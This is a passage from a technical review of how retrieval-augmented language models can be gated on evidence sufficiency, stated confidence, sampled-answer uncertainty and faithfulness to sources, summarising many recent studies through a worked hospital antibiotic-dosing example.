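None of this protects against text that contains a wrong answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and gave the passage to small open models. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that, in that study, an instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A sufficiency gate would probably let the altered passage through too.

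### Combining sufficiency with confidence

Joren and colleagues' own gate, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence, uses a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several inputs into a probability. If $c$ is the stated confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient text and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance that the answer is wrong is

$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}$$

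A developer builds the gate as follows:

1. Run the system on questions with known answers, and record $c$, $s$ and whether each answer was wrong.
2. Fit the weights $b_0$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ to those records.
3. Try many thresholds on $P(\text{wrong})$ and plot the accuracy of the released answers against coverage.
4. Choose a point on that curve, and withhold any new answer whose estimated chance of error is above the corresponding threshold.

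Suppose the hospital's fitted weights are $b_0=2$, $b_1=-4$ and $b_2=-1$, and it accepts an estimated error chance of up to 15%. The model outputs a confidence of 0.90 in its antibiotic dose, and the judge labels the adult page insufficient. The bracketed sum in the exponent is then 2 − 4(0.90) = −1.6, which gives an estimated 17% chance of error, so the gate withholds the answer. If the text were sufficient, the same confidence would give 7%, and the gate would release the answer.

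With these weights, the formula amounts to two confidence thresholds, 0.68 when the text is sufficient and 0.93 when it isn't. The higher threshold lets the gate keep some of the correct answers that a sufficiency gate would discard, but it also lets through wrong answers if the model's confidence is high enough. If the model had stated a confidence of 0.95 in the wrong dose, the gate would have passed that answer to the pharmacist.

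This gate raised the share of released answers that were correct by 2–10% compared with a gate on confidence alone. The gain was more than 10% for Gemma 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same dataset at around 70% coverage.

For Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, the fitted weight on sufficiency was zero, so the label added nothing. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and Joren and colleagues think its low confidence already identified most of the errors. The choice of judge may also have contributed. To save computation, the gate used FLAMe, which processed the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labeled it sufficient if any one chunk was. This procedure can miss an answer that depends on facts in different chunks, and MuSiQue consists of questions that require combining several facts.

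### Scorers trained for the task

Running a large model as a judge on every question is slow and expensive, so several groups have trained smaller scorers. It is hard to show that these scorers have learned to recognise sufficient text rather than some side effect of how the test was made. Chen and colleagues found that counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage scored 0.993 (guessing scores 0.5) at separating answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the same passage.

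Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) met the same problem in a pilot for *SURE-RAG*, where a classifier that used only length outperformed their method. Their scorer works after the model has drafted an answer, so it is closer to an entailment test. A small language model estimates whether each passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. A logistic regression then combines these estimates with measures of disagreement and uncertainty to label the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported. The system releases only supported answers whose final score reaches a threshold.

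Assessing the passages together helps because simpler rules fail in predictable ways. A rule that uses only the most supportive passage misses gaps in a chain of facts, and a rule that averages all the passages can hide a clear contradiction. On a test set that Qiu and colleagues built from HotpotQA, SURE-RAG scored 0.91 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the three labels. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on a sample of the same test. A simpler model that took the question, answer and passages as a single input scored 0.89, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o seems to come from training on this kind of data.

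The benefit for a gate was limited to low coverage. The table shows the share of released answers that the evidence didn't support.

| Coverage | SURE-RAG | Average over passages |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.4% | 25.9% |
| 50% | 36.0% | 37.8% |
| 70% | 54.6% | 53.5% |

The high rates at high coverage are partly due to the test's design, since four of its five types of example lack support. SURE-RAG's low score on outside data is more serious. On HaluBench, a separate collection of safe and unsafe answers, its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low score to HaluBench's longer, more natural answers and to labels that don't match their own. A hospital's questions and answers would probably differ from the training data in similar ways.

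Chen and colleagues' scorer, RINSE, performed better. It checks whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. They fitted its main parts without data from the dataset under test. Averaged over six datasets, it ranked sufficient text above a matched insufficient text 83.7% of the time. Joren and colleagues' prompt scored 78.4% with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, and 54.0% with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-6 Luna was at a disadvantage because its yes-or-no labels often tied. On passages from real searches, RINSE scored 81.3% and GPT-6 Luna scored 80.0%.

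These figures compare closely matched cases, usually with the same question or the same passage on both sides, but a gate has to apply one threshold to every question. When Chen and colleagues put RINSE in front of their 12 models as a gate, the models answered fewer of the insufficient cases (51.1% on average, down from 63.6%), but also fewer of the sufficient ones (78.3%, down from 86.1%). With 300 cases of each kind, the gate stopped about 38 unsupported answers and 23 supported ones per model.

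Researchers also disagree about what such a scorer should predict. Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the text, whichever model reads them. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) defines it as the chance that a particular model will answer correctly using that text and its knowledge from training. A gate based on this second definition lets through correct answers that a strict sufficiency gate would block, but it also lets through answers that no retrieved document supports. A bank or hospital may be unable to accept those answers if staff have to trace each one to a source.

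To train their scorer, Li and colleagues showed a model the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sampled ten answers each time, and taught the model to predict the share that would be correct. One question asked whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. Answering it takes three passages, which identify the religion as Islam, the convert as Ali, and the arbitrator as Abu Musa Ashaari. The first two are little help without the third. When questions like this were missing the last passage, the model's average confidence before training was 0.71, although it answered correctly only 6% of the time. After training, its average confidence was 0.16.

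Li and colleagues also tested the scorer across two medical datasets, one of real emergency admissions and one of exam-style cases, training it on each and testing it on the other. In both directions it ranked cases better than the untrained model did, but its confidence stayed close to the success rate in its training data. When trained on exam cases, it gave scores that were too low for the real admissions, where the model usually succeeded, and further from the true success rates than the untrained model's scores. A hospital that adopted the scorer would have to set a new threshold using its own cases.

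## Does retrieved text make models more confident when they are wrong?

Retrieved text usually helps a model answer more questions correctly, but it also tends to make the model more confident in its remaining wrong answers. A confidence threshold then has fewer errors to filter out but is more likely to miss each one. The most direct evidence comes from small models, and tests on larger models are only partly comparable.

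### Four ways to measure confidence

A language model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token. The probability of a whole answer $r$ with $N$ tokens is the product:

$$P(r)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(r_n\mid \text{prompt},\,r_1,\dots,r_{n-1})$$

Longer answers score lower simply because the score is a product of more token probabilities. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.66, and eight give 0.43. Researchers often correct for this by taking the $N$th root of the product, where $N$ is the number of tokens. Both answers then score 0.9.

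Token probabilities also depend on wording, so "every eight hours" and "three times a day" compete with each other although they mean the same dose. Semantic entropy avoids this problem. The software samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how the probability is spread over the groups. For a set $C$ of groups with probabilities $p_c$, one version is

$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\ln p_c$$

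Suppose the hospital's model answers the kidney question ten times without any documents. Five answers are 500 mg every eight hours, and five are 500 mg once a day. If the two groups are equally probable, the entropy is 0.69. With the standard adult page in the prompt, all ten answers are 500 mg every eight hours. The entropy falls to 0, its lowest possible value, even though every answer is wrong.

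A third approach compares only the sampled answers, so it works with commercial models that don't provide probabilities. The simplest version measures the share of samples that match the main answer. Another measures disagreement as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. For ten answers, this is 0.5 if they split evenly between two unrelated answers, 0.18 if they split nine to one, and 0 if they all mean the same.

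Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes the least compute of the methods, since it needs only one call. However, the number depends on how the model has learned to express its own certainty.

### What happened when researchers added text

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, tested seven measures of uncertainty, four based on token probabilities and three on disagreement. They used 3,000 questions from each of three factual datasets (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) and two models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters each. For each question, they sampled ten answers to estimate uncertainty and checked the most likely answer against the answer key.

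The models answered with no text, with passages from three search methods, with a deliberately irrelevant document, and with a "gold" document that contained the answer. The table shows the disagreement measure on PopQA.

| Text in the prompt | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Irrelevant document | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| BM25 passages | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Contriever passages | 0.09 | 0.06 |
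| BM25 passages, reranked | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Gold document | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Without any added text, Mistral's answers varied about as much as if they were split evenly between two options. Adding an irrelevant document made them nearly unanimous, and the gold document made them only slightly more so. On PopQA, all seven uncertainty measures fell for both models with every kind of text.

The low uncertainty measured with irrelevant documents may reflect refusals as well as wrong answers, because ten identical refusals also count as perfect agreement. In *I Don't Know* (2026), a test with 30 questions, systems built on a GPT model and a Mistral model responded to irrelevant text with "I don't know" in 234 of 240 runs. Soudani and colleagues found that when an irrelevant document left Mistral's answer to a PopQA question unchanged, uncertainty stayed about the same. Most of the fall in uncertainty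 from 0.48 to 0.05 therefore seems to come from questions where the document changed the answer, and some of the new answers may have been refusals.

### How uncertainty should change

More direct evidence comes from splitting the questions by how retrieval affected the answer. Soudani and colleagues proposed five rules, which they call axioms, for how uncertainty should respond to retrieved text. The table compares these rules with the disagreement measure for Llama 2 on PopQA. The first four rows use passages from Contriever, and the last uses irrelevant documents.

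| Answer after adding text | Uncertainty should | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, and the text supports it | Fall | 0.230 | 0.043 |
| Same answer, but the text contradicts it | Rise | 0.228 | 0.073 |
| Changes from wrong to right | Fall | 0.588 | 0.035 |
| Changes from right to wrong | Rise | 0.320 | 0.115 |
| Same answer, and the text is unrelated | Stay about the same | 0.256 | 0.309 |

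The second and fourth rows show the confident errors. When the passages turned a right answer into a wrong one, disagreement should have risen, but it fell by almost two thirds. All seven measures mostly violated these two axioms, and none fully satisfied the fifth across the three datasets. For the second row, the researchers counted every wrong answer as contradicted by the passage, although a passage from a real search may not address the question. They got similar results when a language model trained to detect contradictions compared the answer with the text.

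After retrieval, the wrong answers in the table still show more disagreement than the right ones, so the measure can still rank them to some extent. But the scale has shifted, so a developer who adds retrieval has to set the threshold again. If they had chosen a threshold of 0.2 by testing the model without documents, all four averages in the first four rows would now pass it.

### Weighting uncertainty by support

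Soudani and colleagues' correction multiplies the uncertainty $U$ by a factor that depends mainly on whether the text supports the new answer:

$$U_{\text{new}}=(1.20-\alpha)\,U,\qquad \alpha=0.05\,E+0.05\,S_1+0.90\,S_2$$

Here $E$ is how closely the model's answers with and without the retrieved text agree, $S_1$ is how well the text supports the answer given without it, and $S_2$ is how well the text supports the answer given with it. Each runs from 0 to 1. The researchers chose the weights using 300 validation questions per dataset. Their best version measures support with MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model.

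Suppose the hospital's model gives the adult dose both with and without the adult page, so $E$ is 1. If the checker takes the kidney failure into account and gives a support score of 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.145 and the uncertainty rises by about 5%. If the checker only checks whether the sentence matches the page and gives 0.95, $\alpha$ is 0.95 and the uncertainty falls by three quarters, so the correction makes the dangerous answer look much safer.

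With Llama 2 and Contriever, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on Natural Questions, from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. On Natural Questions, uncertainty rose, as it should, in 47% of cases where the answer went from right to wrong, up from 36% without the correction. For wrong answers that stayed the same, it rose in about a third of cases with or without the correction. The correction also requires the system to answer every question twice. The axioms assume that the retrieved text is true, so the correction would greatly reduce the uncertainty of an answer copied from the hospital's withdrawn kidney page.

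### Do newer models behave the same way?

Llama 2 and Mistral 7B are old and small by current standards. The closest repeat uses a somewhat newer but even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared its stated confidence in three settings, and looked only at questions it got wrong in all three. This rules out the possibility that search fixes the doubtful errors and leaves behind the ones about which the model was already confident. The results on Natural Questions were:

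| Setting | Accuracy on all questions | Average confidence on the shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 15.5% | 0.879 |
| Search, following instructions | 34.3% | 0.901 |
| Search, after training to use it | 43.1% | 0.948 |

The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where confidence on the shared errors rose from 0.859 to 0.967. Part of the final step may be due to the training rather than the retrieved text. The effect also depended on the tool. When the model could run code to solve maths problems, confidence on its shared errors fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on one set. Xuan and colleagues think this is because code gives a definite result that can expose a mistake, whereas search returns noisy text.

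Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.4. When given passages from real searches, all four models had average errors above 0.4.

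They then gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Average confidence went up when the extra passages were irrelevant or merely on the same subject. When the extra passages contradicted the first by supporting a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, but the calibration error rose by about a third.

Evidence on larger models is more scattered. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested models including Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-80B on questions they answered correctly both with and without documents. Relevant documents significantly raised confidence in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The first axiom requires this increase, so the result isn't evidence that retrieved text makes models more confident in wrong answers.

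In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) isolated the effect of irrelevant text, although they used maths problems and Shakespeare's plays rather than search results. They showed Qwen3-32B its own nearly finished reasoning and asked it to rate its confidence in it. The model gave the top rating to 62.0% of the solutions with no extra text, and to 90.4% when about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the same problems and reasoning.

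Extra text also made models check their work less. When Qwen3-32B resumed its reasoning with the long text in the prompt, it finished within 64 tokens in 46% of cases, versus 21% without it. On olympiad problems, the newer Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning when the prompt included irrelevant text, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. A long prompt full of marginally relevant search results could plausibly have a similar effect, but this experiment doesn't test that.

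*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for irrelevant documents. It used multiple-choice questions and counted how many options a system had to list to include the right one about 90% of the time. Adding ten irrelevant documents to ten retrieved ones made most systems less certain on two of three tasks and had little effect on the third. The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. The researchers set the cutoff for listing an option using questions with known answers, so the lists tend to get longer when accuracy falls. Stated confidence and agreement between samples are not tied to accuracy in this way.

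The strongest models tested are the six in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a small company study that included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The models answered 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, with three runs each. Accuracy was 83–89% when the folder contained only the documents needed and 67–81% when it also contained others. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez did not test the models without documents, so the study can't show whether the documents raised that confidence.

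In a separate quiz on reading charts, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8 out of 100 and got 84.3% right, while Fable 5 stated 89.3 and got 97.1% right. A bank that applied the same confidence threshold to both could easily trust the less accurate model more.

### Text that misleads

Retrieved text can also be false, like the withdrawn kidney page. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied what happens when a model that knows the right answer reads a false passage. They had a language model write plausible but incorrect passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered every question with no passage, with a correct passage and with a misleading one, 15 times each.

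The important cases are questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without text but less than 40% of the time with the misleading passage. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, most clearly in Gemma3-12B, although it should have risen if the models had detected a conflict between the passage and their own knowledge. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Their measure covers the tokens the model was most certain about, so it could miss uncertainty in other parts of an answer.

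Zhou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict errors from the model's internal activity. These mostly did better than token probabilities or asking the model whether it was right, with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.83. But the comparison used general-knowledge and maths questions, not the misleading passages, so it is unclear whether the classifiers would catch errors caused by those passages.

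Newer and much larger models are also easy to mislead, at least with a different kind of false text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, introduced FakeContext-Bench, a set of 3,500 questions in seven subjects. Each prompt contains a false rule, such as a pseudoscientific theory, and several worked examples that follow it. The model then gets a question to which the false rule and the real one give different answers. Among responses that matched either answer, the share that matched the real one was:

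| Model | Share following the real rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

FakeContext-Bench measures answers rather than confidence, and its false rules come from statements and worked examples in the prompt, not from search results. Most of the effect came from the examples. In a test on Qwen3 models, removing them raised the share of real answers by an average of 30 percentage points, while removing only the false statement raised it by 7.5. Retrieved documents seldom contain a series of worked examples of a false rule, so the figures probably overstate how often a false passage would mislead these models. They do show that a more capable model doesn't necessarily reject false text.

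### Fewer errors, but harder to catch

In most tests, retrieval lowers the total number of errors. The problem concerns the errors that remain, and it does not mean that a hospital would be safer without retrieval. In Xuan and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, search more than doubled accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues found that plain retrieval made Llama 3.1 8B more accurate on seven of eight tasks, including health claims, where accuracy rose from 45% to 54%. The exception was a coding task on which the model already scored 88% without retrieval.

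The number of errors that get past the gate matters to users. Suppose retrieval reduces the hospital's errors from 40 to 25 per 100 questions. If a confidence gate misses half of the errors without retrieval but four fifths of them with retrieval, 20 confident wrong answers reach the pharmacists in both cases, although the hospital still benefits from more correct answers. Models also tend to abstain less often when they have text, which could push that number above 20.

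### Attempts at repair

One approach is to train the model to account for poor passages when it states its confidence. Liu and colleagues' method, NOVA (noise-aware verbal confidence calibration), adds false, irrelevant or merely related passages to questions from HotpotQA. The model judges whether each passage can answer the question and whether the passages agree, then gives an answer and a confidence level. The researchers fine-tune the model on about 2,000 of the responses that judge the passages correctly and whose confidence best matches whether the answer was right.

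This reduced average calibration error from 0.41 to 0.27 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.37 to 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, with smaller reductions for the other two models. All four stayed above 0.25, a level that Liu and colleagues describe as unsatisfactory. The method trains the model to rely on its own knowledge when passages conflict or don't help. That works for trivia questions, but a hospital whose guidance is contradictory would usually prefer the model to abstain.

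Calibration also depends on when a model is asked for its confidence. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small search models for their confidence after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier figure was better calibrated for all four models tested. They then trained models with a reward proportional to both stated confidence figures when the answer was right, and an equal penalty when it was wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the average calibration error from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712, with almost no change in accuracy.

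The bet is flawed because stating high confidence earns the highest expected reward whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. A model that maximized this reward would state the same confidence for an answer with a 55% chance of being right as for one with a 95% chance.

Xu and colleagues' comparison also shows why calibration error is not enough to judge a gate. Simply rescaling the original model's confidence gave an even lower calibration error, 0.151, but an AUROC of only 0.538. Average confidence was closer to average accuracy, but the rescaled scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

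Another repair is to make measured changes to the input and track how the model's uncertainty responds. *An Automatic Method to Estimate Correctness of RAG* (Zhang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) uses that response to predict whether an answer is correct. It reports an average squared error of 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.04. This doesn't establish how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones, because if the scores being predicted vary little, always predicting the average could produce an equally small error.

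Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, apply the idea to systems that search several times before answering. Their method first produces an answer. It then returns to a random step and either rewords the search query or tells the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again. Alternatively, it has the model check its final answer. The system continues from there to a new answer. After several repeats, the confidence is the share of new answers that match the original.

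Ordinary sampling uses a fixed set of passages, so all ten samples are based on the same adult dosing page. With this method, the samples can draw on different documents, so an answer that depends on one poor search is more likely to change. The method consulted an average of 25 different documents per question, compared with 16 for other methods. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 across five systems and three datasets, more than 5% better than the best alternatives, and it could match their performance with about three samples instead of ten. In the pharmacy, a reworded query might find a kidney table that the first search missed, but only if someone had loaded the table. Nobody had, so every search would miss it and the samples could still agree on the adult dose.

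## Does an answer that matches its sources tend to be correct?

Checking an answer against its sources catches many claims that the model invented, which no retrieval score can do. Passing this check is a much weaker sign that the answer is correct, because a source can be wrong, out of date or about a different case.

### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A common way to measure faithfulness comes from RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues (2025), in *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures*, describe its three steps. The software identifies every claim in the answer, checks whether each one follows from the retrieved text, and computes

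$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{number of claims the retrieved text supports}}{\text{total number of claims}}$$

Suppose the hospital assistant gives the pharmacist a longer answer from the standard adult page, with four claims:

| Claim | Does the adult page support it? |
|---|---|
| The drug treats bacterial chest infections | Yes |
| The usual dose is 500 mg every eight hours | Yes |
| Patients can take it with or without food | Yes |
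| Patients in kidney failure need no change of dose | No |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. A gate with a threshold of 0.7 would release this answer, although the unsupported claim is the one that could harm the patient. Six more harmless facts copied from the page would raise the score to 0.9. The hospital could require support for every claim instead, but then a single mistake by the checker could block a good answer.

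Either a small entailment model or an LLM judge, a general language model with instructions, can decide whether the text supports a claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked a judge about each claim and compared the probabilities it gave to the tokens "Yes" and "No":

$$P(\text{support})=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

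The result also depends on how the software splits the answer into claims. One claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison. The source included the possible prison term but not the arrest date, and the judge gave the whole claim a support score of 0.00. If the software had split the claim in two, the part about the prison term should have passed.

### When a faithful answer is correct

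Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish faithfulness from factuality, which is whether a claim is true. An answer can have either property without the other, as the kidney question shows:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The hospital has loaded the kidney table, and the answer repeats its dose | The search finds the withdrawn kidney page, and the answer repeats its dose |
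| Unfaithful | The search finds only the adult page, but the model recalls the right kidney dose | The search finds only the adult page, and the model invents a kidney dose |

A perfect faithfulness gate would release both answers in the top row and withhold both in the bottom row, as its developers intend. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) explicitly targets support rather than truth, on the grounds that a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages.

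An answer that matches its source is reliably correct only if the source is true, in force at the relevant time and applicable to the case, and if the answer addresses the question. Medical sources go out of date fairly often. Ishihara and colleagues cite an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law, that about 20% of authoritative medical sources do so within five years.

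Always using the newest source doesn't solve this, because the right source can depend on the question. Ishihara and colleagues are designing a system for Japanese medical lawsuits. Courts in these cases judge negligence by the medical standards at the time of treatment, but use the latest knowledge available when oral proceedings close to decide whether the treatment caused the harm. An answer that faithfully repeats a guideline from the year of treatment could therefore be right about negligence and wrong about causation.

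*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) describes errors caused by wrong sources in a system that answers questions about 947 AI policy documents. One question asked how South Korea's public sector was expected to speed up AI adoption. The collection had no documents on this, so the search returned passages from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia, and the model presented their contents as South Korean policy. Another question asked which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 created AI research institutes. The collection had only earlier years' acts, and some versions of the system presented their provisions as part of the 2026 act.

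As with the kidney dose, a faithfulness check is likely to catch these errors only if its input also includes the question, because the foreign document supports a sentence such as "The government will use procurement to encourage adoption".

### Better search, same accuracy

Mathur and colleagues improved their search, but the answers didn't become more accurate. Training three versions of their search model on the policy documents raised mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, from 0.64 to between 0.73 and 0.75. On 300 questions, however, average answer accuracy fell from 0.605 to 0.580 with the trained search. The fall is small enough to be chance, but there was clearly no large gain in accuracy.

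Part of the explanation may be that the search improved only near the top of the list. The language model read the first 20 passages, which included 59% of the relevant passages with the original search and 48–51% with the trained versions. But the labels favoured the original search, because the researchers chose which passages to label from that search's results.

They also trained the language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Its faithfulness rose from 0.78 to 0.80 in a separate test, while its accuracy with the original search stayed about the same (0.601). GPT-5.4, a much larger model, reached an accuracy of 0.777 without documents or web search. The comparison shows that a good faithfulness score is weak evidence of accuracy.

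### How often the two come apart

Some systems score much higher on faithfulness than on correctness for harmless reasons. In *ORBITAI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) asked 100 questions about an invented company's documents, task list and chat messages. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite could search only the documents, it scored 0.835 for faithfulness and 0.53 for correctness. Many of the answers were in the task list or the chat, and a response that admits the information is missing counts as faithful but incorrect. Much of the gap may therefore come from proper abstentions rather than confident errors. Both scores are rough because the software graded answers by matching keywords.

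Confident errors can be much rarer than that gap suggests. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* tested three commercial products and reports that, on questions the documents could answer, about 2% of each product's answers were wrong even though it had returned sources. Faithful errors can't have been more common than that, but their rate would be higher in a collection with more outdated or contradictory documents.

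Systems with similar accuracy can also differ in how well they use their sources. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tested models that search several times before answering. On Natural Questions, Search-R1 gave exactly the right answer 48.0% of the time, and DeSA, a model of the same size, did so 46.8% of the time. An LLM judge found that Search-R1's reasoning made proper use of the retrieved text in 68.5% of cases, compared with 25.5% for DeSA. The judge assessed the reasoning steps, not the final answer, but the result suggests that DeSA often reached correct answers without using the retrieved text properly.

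### Estimating truth separately

Fadeeva and colleagues tested whether a faithfulness score predicts correct answers. They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. They measured faithfulness with AlignScore, a small model trained to judge factual consistency. The table shows how well each score identifies wrong answers, on a scale where 0 means dropping the lowest-scoring answers is no better than dropping answers at random, and 1 means it removes the wrong answers first.

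| Answering model | AlignScore | Semantic entropy | FRANQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.207 | 0.525 | 0.541 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.477 |
| Llama 8B | 0.224 | 0.519 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.158 | 0.261 | 0.283 |

Faithfulness was a weak predictor of correctness, and semantic entropy was a better one for three of the four models. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to include plausible false details, such as wrong dates or people. AlignScore's result for Llama 3B fell to −0.028, slightly worse than chance, while semantic entropy still reached 0.447.

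FRANQ, the researchers' own method, estimates the chance that an answer is true in two parts. If $f$ is the probability that the answer is faithful, then

$$P(\text{true})=f\cdot P(\text{true}\mid\text{faithful})+(1-f)\cdot P(\text{true}\mid\text{unfaithful})$$

AlignScore supplies $f$. For short answers, the other two probabilities come from measures of how much sampled answers vary, adjusted using 200 training questions per dataset.

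Suppose the hospital's model is given only the adult page but produces the right kidney dose from its training. The estimated probability that the answer is faithful to the page is $f=0.05$, and the estimated probability that it is true is 0.9 if it is faithful and 0.8 if it is not. FRANQ gives the answer a score of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.81, so it could pass a gate that would reject it on faithfulness alone.

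The withdrawn kidney page is a harder case. If $f$ is 0.95 and the other two estimates are 0.9 and 0.2, the result is about 0.87, and the dangerous dose passes. For the test with false passages, Fadeeva and colleagues estimated the truth of faithful answers differently, using the probability that the model gives the same answer without seeing the passages. If that probability is 0.2 for the dangerous dose, the result falls to 0.2. This works only if the model already has some idea of the right dose.

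In the table's tests, FRANQ beat the best single measure of uncertainty by only about 0.01 to 0.02 for each model. Its main benefit for a gate may be that it doesn't automatically reject a correct answer for lacking support.

### Different tools count different things

Two tools can both report "faithfulness" but measure different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used the DeepEval toolkit to compare five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. The last two columns show how relevant the retrieved passages were and how directly the answers addressed the questions.

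| Search method | Faithfulness | Precision of retrieved text | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 0.897 | 0.809 | 0.695 |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.696 |
| Reranking | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.701 |
| Several rewordings of the question | 0.897 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Search for varied passages | 0.893 | 0.824 | 0.658 |
| No search | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.287 |

Faithfulness hardly changed between search methods, even though the quality of the passages did. It was highest with no passages, so a developer who looked only at this score would conclude that the assistant works best with search turned off. This happens because DeepEval lowers the score only when an answer contradicts the passages, which is impossible when there are none.

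The same rule would give the four-claim answer about the antibiotic a perfect score. The adult page doesn't mention kidney failure, so it doesn't contradict the claim that patients with kidney failure need no dose change. RAGAS would give that answer 0.75.

Bal and Puhan attribute the steady scores to their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages and to say when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers, which may also have raised the scores. A small pilot from November 2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, supports Bal and Puhan's explanation. It used three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. After the researcher added one sentence telling it to answer only from the material, it made none.

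In the same pilot, RAGAS was a poor way to find unsupported claims. The author labelled 20 responses by hand and judged that 15 contained an unsupported claim. RAGAS scored all 20 below 1, which flagged every response as containing an unsupported claim, so it matched the author's labels on 15. No lower threshold separated those 15 from the other five. RAGAS counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A gate built on this score could withhold an answer because it mentions missing information.

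The choice of judge changed the pilot's results too. With Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 25% of Haiku's answers to the covered parts included an added claim, and Haiku scored 10 percentage points higher overall than Llama 3.1 8B. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, that share rose to 56% and Haiku no longer scored higher than Llama. Many of the disputed answers overstated the source, for example by presenting a score that "most programmes" require as the score an applicant needs.

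The pilot had only 30 cases, and one person wrote them, set the grading rules and labelled the responses. It is good evidence that these failures occur, but not good evidence of how common they are.

### How accurate the checkers are

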